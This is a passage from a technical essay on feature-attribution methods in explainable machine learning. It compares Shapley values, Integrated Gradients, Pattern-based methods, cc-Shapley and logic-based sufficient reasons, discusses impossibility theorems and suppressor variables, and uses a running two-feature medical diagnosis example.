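The axioms limit which features can have a score of zero, but they don't fix the other scores. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies it by the distance each feature moves. Since x1 is the smaller value all along the line, it gets the full score of 1 and x2 gets 0. The Shapley value raises one feature at a time. The minimum stays at 0 until both have been raised, so the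 feature raised second gets the full score, and each feature gets ½ when averaged over the two orders.

Both methods satisfy the two parts of the axiom, and each method's scores add up to the change in the output. Each fits a reasonable idea of use. A small change in x2 would not affect the output at this input, which favours Integrated Gradients, but x1 could not have raised the output without x2, which favours the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference "somewhat subjective".

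Further axioms can single out one method, but then people can disagree about the axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from four different sets of axioms, after other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The uniqueness theorem for the Shapley value does not specify the value function v. Sundararajan and Najmi list many choices of v from the literature that give very different scores, and they conclude that this variety makes the theorem meaningless as a reason to trust any one choice. The Dummy axiom can also hold for v but fail for the model, as it does in Janzing and colleagues' example of a feature the model ignores.

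Sarpong and Commey infer that the question of which of two attribution methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right if axioms are the only standard. But someone who wants to know whether a diagnosis would change if the baseline were 0 has another standard, because they can run the model with that baseline.

### The impossibility theorems

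Bilodeau and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2024) examined whether attribution scores can answer questions of this kind. Their theorems cover every method that is complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over a set of reference inputs. It is *linear* in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients under mild conditions on f. The theorems don't cover the gradient or LIME, and Bilodeau and colleagues left the conditional Shapley value to future work.

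Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some distance δ of its present value, and has two possibilities in mind, for instance that the output rises or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and may apply any rule to them. Let p₀ be the rule's success rate when the first possibility is true and p₁ its success rate when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The main theorem is that

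p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1

Ignoring the scores and tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1, so no rule based on these scores has a better guarantee than guessing.

One feature is enough to see why. Let the input be 1 and the only reference input 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Consider these models:

- f(t) = t
- f(t) = 3t up to t = ½, and 2 − t after that
- f(t) = 2t up to t = ½, and 1 after that

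All of them equal 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1, so the feature's score is 1 in each case. Near the input, however, the first model rises, the second falls and the third stays constant, and a user can't tell from the score which of these is happening. Conversely, a model that equals t near the input can have any score, because its behavior there doesn't determine its value at 0.

The general proof follows the same plan. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input, add a straight piece further away, and adjust its slope until the average output over the references produces the score they want. Linearity lets them do this for one feature in a model with many. This gives two models that behave differently near the input but have identical scores. Any rule based on the scores must treat the two models alike, so if it picks the second possibility with probability p, then p₁ is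 at most p and p₀ is at most 1 − p.

The proof requires some reference inputs outside the neighbourhood and a class of models broad enough to include the bent functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition but linear models do not, so the theorem does not apply to someone who knows that x1 − x2 is linear. That person can divide the baseline's score of 1 by its difference from the mean, −1, to recover its weight of −1. The marker is at its mean, so the same calculation gives 0/0 and its weight remains unknown.

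Complete and linear attribution methods exist, but the result shows that their scores have no guaranteed connection with what the model does near the input. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, for a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the score has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. This result is weaker than the theorem because the score still does better than a coin toss.

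They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. For a sample of inputs, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see how the network responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

The test was harsh on one of its two tasks, which was to say whether raising a feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues treated a higher score as a sign that it would. This rule fails for x1 − x2, where the patient's baseline has a score of +1 but raising it lowers the output. Even for a linear model, the sign of a SHAP score depends on both the feature's weight and whether the feature is above or below its mean, so the sign is right only about half the time if features are as often below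 their means as above. This may be why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum, since no feature can be below its minimum. The rule follows published applications of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, so the experiment is fair evidence about how people interpret scores, but weaker evidence about what a careful user could learn from them. The other task, detecting whether small changes matter at all, avoids the problem with signs because it used only the size of the score.

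### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question exactly and then run the model as often as the answer requires. They work this out for the question of whether a feature matters within a range of width δ. The user picks n values at random from the range and reports an effect if any of them produces one. This test never reports an effect that isn't there. If a real effect reaches at least ε, the test finds it with a probability of at least

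1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and an effect of 0.01, five runs already give a probability of 92%. The cost grows quickly if several features vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

Without the limit L, the output could jump between any two tested values, and no number of runs could rule that out. So proving that a model uses a feature, in the sense of influence, is much easier than proving that it doesn't.

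In the medical example, running the model once or twice answers most questions a doctor might have about a wrongly recorded baseline. This remedy does not give a single number for how much the model used the baseline, but the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues show how little such a number can guarantee.

### Later results on what scores can show

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a broader negative result. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might plausibly be. SHAP fails this test if the model could be any decision tree, and the gradient fails it if the model could be any differentiable function. The second result is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' proof that the gradient is reliable for small enough changes, because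 a differentiable function can follow its gradient for a tiny distance and then turn away, and the gradient alone doesn't show how tiny that distance is.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) try to repair SHAP. They consider a doctor who plots the interventional SHAP values for age across many patients in a heart disease model. In one of their plots, the values rise with age, which suggests that the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older. But when they increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age can change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show this.

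The problem disappears if the model is additive, meaning a sum of separate functions of single features, because the plot then shows the model's response exactly. The model x1 − x2 is additive, so plotting the baseline's score against its value for many patients gives a straight line with a slope of −1. The slope shows the direction of the baseline's effect, which one patient's score of +1 does not. Additivity does not make a single score reliable, however, because the counterexamples of Bilodeau and colleagues are additive too.

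Since few practical models are additive, Günther and colleagues suggest that providers add an "explanation card" to the scores. For the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, the card shows the SHAP values for age and the largest and smallest changes in the output from varying age in each neighbour's record. If these changes are far apart, the plot is a poor guide to how the model responds to age. It is unclear what the SHAP values still contribute, since the added information comes from running the model on altered inputs, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

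Other impossibility results concern correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if two correlated features are interchangeable, then for every model that ranks one of them first, there is an equally accurate model that ranks the other first. In its simulations, the order of two features with equal effects flipped nearly half the time. This is consistent with the influence view, because the two models compute different functions and an explanation of one need not hold for the other. But it is a serious problem for anyone who hoped the ranking would show which feature matters in the world.

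## Use as carrying information about the target

A doctor who hears that a model based its diagnosis on the patient's baseline will probably conclude that the baseline is related to the disease. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues argue that people usually draw such conclusions from the word "important". For example, if a method highlights a brain region as important for predicting a neurological disease, readers will take the region to be a correlate or even a cause of the disease. Measures of influence don't support this conclusion, since they give the baseline a non-zero score even though it is independent of the disease. Wilming and colleagues therefore propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if it is associated with the target.

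Their claim about what people infer is a stated belief, which they do not test. The practitioner survey gives the claim some indirect support, because many respondents wanted to understand patterns in their data, and a feature's importance is relevant to that aim only if it reflects something in the data.

### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues call this requirement the *statistical association property* (SAP). A method has the SAP if, for every single feature Xⱼ and the target Y,

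the method marks Xⱼ as important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent

Two variables are independent if knowing one never changes the probabilities for the other. The SAP requires every feature that is independent of the target to have a score that is zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the two-feature example, it allows a method to mark x1, the marker, as important, but not x2, the baseline.

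The implication holds in one direction only, so the SAP is a necessary condition for importance and not a full definition. A method that gives every feature a score of zero has the SAP, as does one that ranks features by their correlation with the target without using the model. If the patient records also contained a definitive laboratory test result that the model ignored, a method with the SAP could still mark that result as important. To address this, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that are associated with the target and that a conventional attribution method also picks out. For x1 − x2, that leaves the marker.

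The idea goes back to the brain-recording paper, published in *NeuroImage* in 2014, which warned that the weights of a linear model do not show where the signal is. *Scrutinizing XAI*, first published in 2022, turned this warning into a condition that researchers can check against data. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods*, Wilming and colleagues called the condition a "tentative definition" of importance, although their formula also states the implication in only one direction. The 2026 paper credits Wilming and co-authors with introducing the SAP and says explicitly that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

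Haufe and colleagues defend the requirement that a feature be associated with the target by considering what people want from explanations. Highlighting a suppressor can undermine checks by experts, as with the baseline, and can lead a scientist looking for new associations to pursue a variable that has none. Someone who wants to change the outcome may act on a suppressor, which alters the model's output but leaves the disease as it was. Association is not sufficient for this last purpose either, because a symptom is associated with a disease, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease.

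### How attribution methods come to score a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods* derives the scores of many methods for a more general version of the two-feature example. The target y is again −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the features are

x1 = y + η₁ and x2 = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, and both are independent of y. The original example is the case c = 1 and s1 = s2 = 1, where the two noise terms are identical.

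Apart from a positive scaling factor, the best classifier is

f = x1 − k·x2, with k = c·s1/s2

The weight on x2 comes from correcting for the noise in x1. Given x2, the best guess of that noise is k·x2, and the classifier subtracts this guess from x1. With c = 0.8 and both standard deviations equal to 1, the subtraction raises accuracy from 84% to about 95%. The best classifier ignores x2 only when c = 0.

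The weight on the suppressor can be arbitrarily large, since k grows as s2 shrinks. Looking only at the top-ranked features therefore doesn't exclude suppressors.

The other scores follow from the same formula for f:

| Method | Result for the suppressor, x2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −k |
| LIME | approximately proportional to −k |
| Interventional Shapley value | −k·x2 |
| Integrated Gradients, with reference value x2′ | −k·(x2 − x2′) |
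| Conditional Shapley value | ½ (c²·E[η₁ given x1] − k·x2) |
| Permutation importance | 2c²·s1² |
| Counterfactual: change in x2 that helps to flip the decision | k·f/(1 + k²) |
| Pattern, FIRM and M-plots | 0 |

(The formulas printed in the paper for Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals contain slips. The table gives corrected versions, which lead to the same conclusion.)

As in the original example, the gradient and LIME return the model's weights, while the interventional Shapley value and Integrated Gradients multiply each weight by the feature's distance from a reference point. None of these calculations uses y, so their results don't show whether a weight picks up information about the disease or removes noise.

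A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change that moves the input to the boundary between the two decisions. This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so it usually alters both features. For the patient with x1 = 0 and x2 = −1, it lowers the marker by ½ and raises the baseline by ½. A reader could easily take this as evidence that a higher baseline protects against the disease.

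The conditional Shapley value also fails, which is more surprising because it takes the correlation between the features into account. For the same patient, it gives ½ to each feature. Adding the baseline first doesn't change the expected output, but adding it after the marker raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and the Shapley value averages the two cases. A method can therefore account for the distribution of the data and still violate the SAP, depending on which comparison it makes.

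The methods in the last row consider one feature at a time. An M-plot shows the average output among cases that share a given value of a feature. In the original example the output equals y, so this average is 0 at every value of the baseline and the plot is flat. FIRM (feature importance ranking measure) summarises how much this average varies, so the baseline scores 0. A partial dependence plot also shows an average output for each value, but it combines each baseline with markers from the whole population, including markers that could not occur with it, so it shows a line with slope −k.

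A single counterexample is enough to show that a method lacks the SAP, so the model's simplicity does not weaken the negative results. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, since a method that passes this test may fail another.

### A benchmark with known answers

In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues tested the methods on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were associated with the class. Each image has 8 × 8 pixels and is a weighted sum of three components:

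- The signal has one blob in the upper left corner and one of opposite sign in the lower left. The whole pattern changes sign with the class.
- The distractor has blobs in the upper left and upper right. Its strength varies at random and has nothing to do with the class.
- Background noise, correlated between pixels, covers the whole image.

The upper right corner serves as the baseline. It contains no information about the class, but a classifier can use it to determine how much of the distractor to subtract from the upper left.

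Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained a logistic regression on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, where the signal had a weight of 8% in the sum, the classifiers were almost always right. They mainly measured an explanation by the probability that it scores a pixel with signal higher than a pixel without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect explanation gives 1.

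LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction's score backwards through a neural network, did moderately well. Pattern, FIRM and two versions of Pattern for neural networks came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained signal without a distractor, than to the upper right, which contained no signal.

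The test largely guaranteed Pattern's success, because it defined the correct pixels as those where the signal pattern is non-zero, and Pattern estimates exactly this signal pattern. The other methods' low scores do not show that they were wrong about influence, since the classifiers did put weight on the upper right corner. The benchmark is more useful as a measure of how far the two standards can diverge. Someone who used permutation importance to find the signal in these images would often have looked in the wrong corner.

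For single images, the maps from the winning methods PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the neural-network versions of Pattern, closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps, which makes the maps questionable as explanations of individual decisions.

### Pattern

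The brain-recording paper introduced Pattern as a correction for the weights of linear models. It scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, f(x))

The weights extract the signal from the features, and the pattern shows which features contain that signal. In the two-feature example, f = y, so the marker's score is Cov(y + d, y) = 1 and the baseline's is Cov(d, y) = 0. Multiplying the weights (1, −1) by the features' covariance matrix, which has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), gives the same scores, (1, 0).

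This answer fits the view of Haufe, Wilming and their co-authors exactly, but it depends on the model removing all the noise. Suppose a cruder model uses the marker alone, f = x1. Its output has a covariance of 2 with the marker and 1 with the baseline, so Pattern marks the baseline as important, even though the model ignores it and it is independent of the disease. For x1 − x2, which subtracts the baseline, Pattern gives the baseline a score of 0.

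That result has a sensible interpretation. The cruder model leaves the noise in its output, so it gives positive diagnoses more often to patients with high baselines, and Pattern detects this. A hospital might well want to know about this tendency, but it is a fact about the output, not the disease, so Pattern violates the SAP for this model.

Replacing the output with the target would restore the SAP, because Cov(x2, y) is 0 whatever the model does. But the scores would be the same for every model trained on the same data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, reject this option because it would explain the task rather than the model. When the model is imperfect, such a method must give up either the guarantee about the target or its connection to the model.

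### Extensions to non-linear models

Covariance with the output is a natural summary of a linear model, but most models in need of explanation are not linear. PatternGAM (2025) extends the approach to generalised additive models, which add up separate curves for single features. These models have a reputation for being easy to interpret because a person can look at each curve, but a curve for a suppressor need not be flat. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, summarise PatternGAM and its relatives as refitting each feature to the target on its own. In its simplest form, the importance of a feature is then

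E[Y given Xⱼ] − E[Y]

which is the change in the expected target when only that feature becomes known. This is zero for any feature that is independent of the target, so it has the SAP.

Gjølbye and colleagues introduced PatternLocal for individual predictions of any model. It works in three steps:

1. It fits a linear model around the input, using LIME or a similar method.
2. It takes real cases from the training data and gives more weight to those that resemble the input.
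3. It scores each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the weighted variance of that output plus a constant that stabilises the result.

The second step distinguishes it from LIME, which runs the model on artificial variations of the input and so loses the correlations between features.

Gjølbye and colleagues derive a score of exactly zero for a suppressor in a small non-linear example. The derivation uses the covariances of the whole population, although the method calls for covariances among cases near the input, and the two can differ. In the two-feature example, take the patient at (0, −1), weight other patients by exp(−D²/σ²) as LIME does, and leave out the stabilising constant. The scores then work out as

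1 − 2/(σ² + 4) for the marker and −2/(σ² + 4) for the baseline

With a wide neighbourhood, σ = 10, PatternLocal's values are 0.98 and −0.02, close to Pattern's. With σ = 1 they are 0.6 and −0.4, and as σ approaches zero they approach ½ and −½, which are proportional to the gradient. This happens because restricting the data to similar patients creates an association between baseline and disease that the population does not have. PatternLocal therefore suppresses the baseline only as the neighbourhood widens and the method becomes less local.

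The main test used XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial image problems from Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023). The images are 64 × 64 pixels and show T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In some versions the noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, so background pixels can act as suppressors. When Clark and colleagues compared sixteen attribution methods, most did worse on correlated backgrounds, and a simple edge detector that uses no information about the model often outperformed the attribution methods.

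PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the non-linear problems in this set, except for one with randomly moved and rotated shapes on a correlated background, where edge detectors did as well or better. When Gjølbye and colleagues gradually replaced independent noise with correlated noise in one problem, PatternLocal's performance stayed stable while the other methods got worse.

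A second test, on brain scans with artificial lesions, was much less favourable to PatternLocal than the paper's conclusion that it "consistently outperforms existing methods". About 97% of PatternLocal's importance fell outside the lesions, compared with 89% for Integrated Gradients. PatternLocal's importance would also have to move further to match the lesions, a distance of 0.166 against 0.101 for Integrated Gradients. When Gjølbye and colleagues counted only scores above 0.9, PatternLocal had the best distance, 0.102, but 83% of its importance still lay outside the lesions. The figure for Integrated Gradients was 54%, though its results varied widely from scan to scan.

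The comparison also gave PatternLocal an advantage that users would not have. Gjølbye and colleagues chose its settings, including the width of the neighbourhood, by trying 200 combinations on validation images and keeping the one that came closest to the known answers. They tuned LIME in the same way, but it had fewer settings to adjust, and several competing methods had none. Users could not tune the settings this way on a real scan, because nobody knows which pixels are correct.

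PatternLocal also needs enough representative training data near each input, and it assumes that a feature means roughly the same thing in every input. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for medical images taken from standard angles but doubtful for ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere.

### The exclusive-or problem

Suppose that a and b are independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the target y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Whatever the value of a, y is 1 with probability ½, so y is independent of a. The same holds for b, although the two bits together determine y.

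A method with the SAP must give both bits a score of zero, so it would report no important features for a model that uses only those bits and is always right. A geneticist looking for two genes that cause a disease only in combination would learn nothing from it, although Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex genetic interactions among the purposes of XAI.

The medical example has a milder version of the problem. For the patient at (0, −1), neither feature alone changes the odds, so the formula E[Y given Xⱼ] − E[Y] gives 0 for both, although together they make the diagnosis certain.

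The researchers who proposed the SAP have responded to such cases in several ways. In *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues call relationships that cancel out and leave no statistical trace "rather irrelevant in practice". Exclusive-or does need a fine balance to leave no trace. If each bit is 1 in 60% of cases, then y is 1 in 60% of the cases with a = 0 and in 40% of those with a = 1, so a is associated with the target.

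However, the same defence weakens the case against suppressors, because their independence from the target is just as easily broken. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods*, Wilming and colleagues say they do not expect real suppressors to be perfectly uncorrelated with the target. The SAP permits any score, however large, for a baseline that has even a slight association with the disease, so it seldom forbids anything if exact independence is too rare to worry about.

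Images are also a practical case where single features may carry little information. *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges that objects of different classes can appear in the same places, so that only the relations between pixels distinguish them. It leaves a definition for such cases to future work.

Clark and colleagues then built an exclusive-or problem into XAI-TRIS. Every image contains a T and an L, each either added to the background or subtracted from it, and the class depends on whether the two shapes have the same sign. The benchmark counts all the pixels of both shapes as important. This conflicts with the earlier definition based on statistical dependence, though Clark and colleagues say the two agree. Each shape is added in half the images of each class, so none of its pixels is associated with the class on its own. Under the SAP, the ideal explanation of these images is therefore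 blank. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best on this problem because they highlighted both shapes, which is an error under the SAP.

The small example for PatternLocal has the same difficulty. Its target is the sign of the product of two hidden signals. The first two features each contain one of the signals plus noise, and the third contains only the noise. Gjølbye and colleagues want the first two features to have scores and the third to have none, but each of the three is independent of the target on its own.

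Clark and colleagues allow a feature to be important if it has a statistical association with the target "or is associated to it by construction". The second condition gives the intuitively right answer for exclusive-or, but applying it requires knowing how the data came about, whereas anyone can test data for a statistical association. The designers of an artificial benchmark know how its data came about, but people working with hospital data are often still trying to find this out.

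The definition in the 2026 paper applies to a "univariate feature", meaning a single variable. It could be read as still allowing a method to mark the pair of bits as important, but not either bit alone. The same reading would allow a method to mark the baseline, a suppressor, as part of a pair with the marker, because the two together predict the disease better than the marker does alone.

Martin and Haufe accept the objection and state that univariate importance is insufficient. They illustrate it with the product of two random bits. For bits of 0 and 1 the illustration fails, because a single 0 already settles the product, but it works for −1 and +1, where the product amounts to exclusive-or. Their solution is a Shapley value, called cc-Shapley, that asks how much a feature reveals about the target when someone has set the other features by intervention:

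E[Y given Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y given do(S)]

Here S is a set of other features, and do(S) means fixing their values in the real world rather than observing them. In the medical example, assume that a patient's baseline is a cause of the marker level. Fixing the marker level by intervention removes its dependence on both the baseline and the disease, so the baseline then carries no information about the disease and its score is 0. The marker is still informative when the baseline is fixed, and the marker's score is ½ for the patient at (0, −1). If the target is the exclusive-or of two bits that cause it, both bits receive non-zero scores.

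This is the best answer so far, and it has to draw on causes, as an encryption example shows. In this example, y is a secret bit, b is a random key, and a is the encrypted message, y XOR b. The three bits have the same joint distribution as in the original example, and the same model, a XOR b, recovers y. But here b is pure noise that hides the secret, much as the baseline hides the disease, whereas in the genetic example it is half of the cause. No statistic computed from the three bits can distinguish the two examples. cc-Shapley does distinguish them, giving b a score of 0 in the encryption example and a non-zero score in the genetic one.

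To use cc-Shapley, users must know or estimate the causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which, and Martin and Haufe assume that it leaves out no common causes. They also note that the calculation requires a lot of computing when there are many features, and that pixels are unsuitable for it because a pixel has no fixed meaning from one image to the next. cc-Shapley satisfies only a modified form of the SAP, which guarantees a score of zero for features that the causal graph separates from the target. In the genetic story, the graph connects both bits to the target although neither is statistically associated with it, so the guarantee does not cover them.

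Martin and Haufe's formula also contains the target but not any model's output. Its scores for the marker and the baseline would not change if a hospital replaced the model x1 − x2 with one that ignored both features.

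## Use as belonging to a sufficient reason for one decision

Researchers who apply formal logic to XAI ask what settled one particular decision, without considering the target. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for the smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. They called such a set a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from Boolean logic. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls it a *sufficient reason*, and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls it an abductive explanation. Under the corresponding definition of use, a model used a feature for a decision if the feature belongs to at least one sufficient reason for that decision.

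### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Write v for the input, f(v) for the decision and v_S for the values of the features in a set S. The set S is sufficient if, for every possible input x,

x_S = v_S ⇒ f(x) = f(v)

A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any one of its features. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set S of features whose values can be changed to change the decision. Formally, some input x has the same values as v outside S but f(x) ≠ f(v), and no smaller set inside S has this property. A feature is *relevant* to the decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

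Shih and colleagues give the example of a classifier for university admissions. It considers whether applicants have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have good grades, and it admits those whose estimated probability of admission is at least 50%. For a student with all four, the probabilities in the paper yield three sufficient reasons:

- work experience and good grades
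- a first application, the exam and good grades
- work experience, a first application and the exam

The word "smallest" is ambiguous. None of the three sets contains a smaller sufficient set, so under Marques-Silva's definition all three count and every feature is relevant. If only the set with the fewest features counted, the exam would be irrelevant.

Losing any single feature would not get this student rejected, but losing both work experience and good grades would. A contrastive explanation must include at least one feature from each sufficient reason, because any reason left intact would still guarantee admission. If a set does include a feature from every reason, the remaining features no longer guarantee admission. The contrastive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that overlap with every sufficient reason. In this example, they are all the pairs of features except the exam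 and the first application. Likewise, the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, credit Ignatiev and colleagues with proving this duality in 2020. The same features therefore appear in both kinds of explanation, so a feature's relevance does not depend on which kind is requested.

A feature influences a classifier's decisions exactly when it is relevant to at least one possible decision. If changing the feature alone can flip the decision at some input, the feature is a contrastive explanation there and so is relevant. Conversely, a feature that belongs to a sufficient reason must be able to change the decision for some values of the other features. The two definitions therefore disagree only about features that matter for other inputs but not for the input being explained.

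### A Boolean example

The classifier a OR (b AND c) outputs 1 for the input a = 1, b = 1, c = 0. The value a = 1 guarantees this output whatever b and c are. The values b = 1 and c = 0 do not guarantee it, since the output would be 0 if a were 0. The only sufficient reason is therefore a = 1, and b and c are irrelevant to this decision. Both can still affect the output for other inputs. For instance, if a were 0 and c were 1, changing b would change the output.

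To find the interventional Shapley values, suppose that each unknown bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output is 1 whenever a is known. Otherwise, it is 1/2 if c is known, 3/4 if only b is known, and 5/8 if no feature is known. The Shapley values are 5/12 for a, 1/24 for b and −1/12 for c.

The irrelevant feature b gets all its credit from the third of orders in which it comes first. In those orders, learning that b = 1 raises the average output by 1/8, from 5/8 to 3/4. The score correctly describes how knowing b changes the expected output, but it does not mean that b helped to settle this decision.

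### When Shapley scores reverse the order

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that Shapley values mislead people about which features matter. Their main example is a rule on four bits that could describe an alarm with an off switch and three sensors. The alarm sounds if the switch is not pressed and exactly one sensor has fired. Suppose the switch is not pressed and no sensor has fired, so the alarm is silent. The only sufficient reason for the silence is that none of the three sensors has fired, since pressing the switch would make no difference. But the switch has a Shapley value of 0.17, which is larger in magnitude than each sensor's −0.12.

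A relevant feature can also score zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two binary features. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is 3/2 when the second is 1 and −1/2 when the second is 0. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output. Its Shapley value is still 0, because it raises the average output by 1/4 when added first and lowers it by 1/4 when added second. The second feature is irrelevant but scores 1/4. The same problem occurs in the paper's examples with continuous models.

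To see how common these failures are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables:

| Failure | Functions with at least one case | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

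The paper emphasises the first column of percentages, which counts a function even if only one of its 16 inputs produces a failure. The last column, calculated from the paper's totals, is a better guide to how often a reader of the scores would meet the problem. Neither column shows how often the problem occurs in trained models, because these are not a random selection of Boolean functions. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that rank reversals also occur in functions with more variables.

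A defender of Shapley values could reply that the switch's positive score makes sense because an unpressed switch makes the alarm more likely to sound, and the alarm was silent in spite of it. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this argument because the switch plays no role in producing the silence or in ending it. They add that explanations should be as simple as possible, and that if redundant features were acceptable, one could always list every feature.

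These are good reasons to leave the switch out of a sufficient reason, but they do not show that a score that accounts for the difference between an output and the average output must ignore the switch. The critique does refute a common reading of Shapley values, that a high score means the feature was needed for the decision.

### Repairing the scores

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) traces the problem to the value function, and keeps the Shapley formula itself. The replacement that Létoffé and colleagues describe is

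v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the decision, and 0 otherwise

A feature then has a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the Boolean example, a scores 1 while b and c score 0. In the alarm example, each sensor scores ⅓ and the switch scores 0.

The tool nuSHAP estimates these scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its five top-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", which is fair for their images of handwritten digits, where the average similarity was 0, but too strong for a small dataset of iris flowers, where it was 0.84. The iris dataset has only four features, though, so two rankings of them will overlap somewhat by chance.

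For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. This can make the guarantee almost meaningless when features are continuous. For example, if no other patient in the sample has exactly the same baseline, the baseline alone passes the test because there is no other patient to test it against.

### The marker and the baseline

In the two-feature example, suppose the model diagnoses the disease whenever x1 − x2 is positive. Consider the patient with a marker of 0 and a baseline of −1. With the marker fixed at 0, a baseline of 1 would make the output −1 and the diagnosis negative. With the baseline fixed at −1, a marker of −2 would do the same. Neither value alone guarantees the diagnosis, so the only sufficient reason contains both, and both features are relevant.

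To explain the numerical output instead of the diagnosis, Létoffé and colleagues count a set as sufficient if the output stays within a chosen distance δ of its original value. The answer here is the same for any δ, because changing the free feature can move the output arbitrarily far.

The repaired Shapley value is ½ for each feature. The interventional version gave this patient's marker 0 and the baseline 1, so it assigned no importance to the marker, which is relevant. From the logic-based answer, the doctor learns that the baseline was part of the reason for the diagnosis, whether or not it is associated with the disease. But the answer is the same for every patient, and it does not show whether the baseline raised or lowered the output.

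### Inputs that cannot occur

The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person could have, so an explanation can look worse than it is. Marques-Silva reports a test of Anchors, which searches for a set of feature values that settles a prediction. In four of five datasets, more than 80% of its explanations for boosted trees (models that add up many decision trees) were not sufficient. Marques-Silva acknowledges that the test treats all inputs as possible, and says that later work that accounted for background knowledge had less negative results on average.

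The usual remedy is to add constraints, so that the guarantee covers only possible inputs. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) also gives priority to reasons that cover more of the possible cases. In one of its examples, a decision has an enormous number of sufficient reasons, each containing about half the features. Another feature equals 1 exactly when enough of the others equal 1. Once the method includes this constraint, that feature becomes the only explanation.

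Constraints don't affect the patient's result. The marker is always one unit above or below the baseline, so a marker of 0 still allows a baseline of 1 and a negative diagnosis. Constraints would change the result for Janzing and colleagues' model, which copies its first feature and ignores a second feature that always equals the first. If unequal values are impossible, the second feature guarantees the output on its own and becomes relevant, even though it has no influence. Adding constraints therefore solves one problem but loses the close connection between relevance and influence.

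### Reasons that are too long

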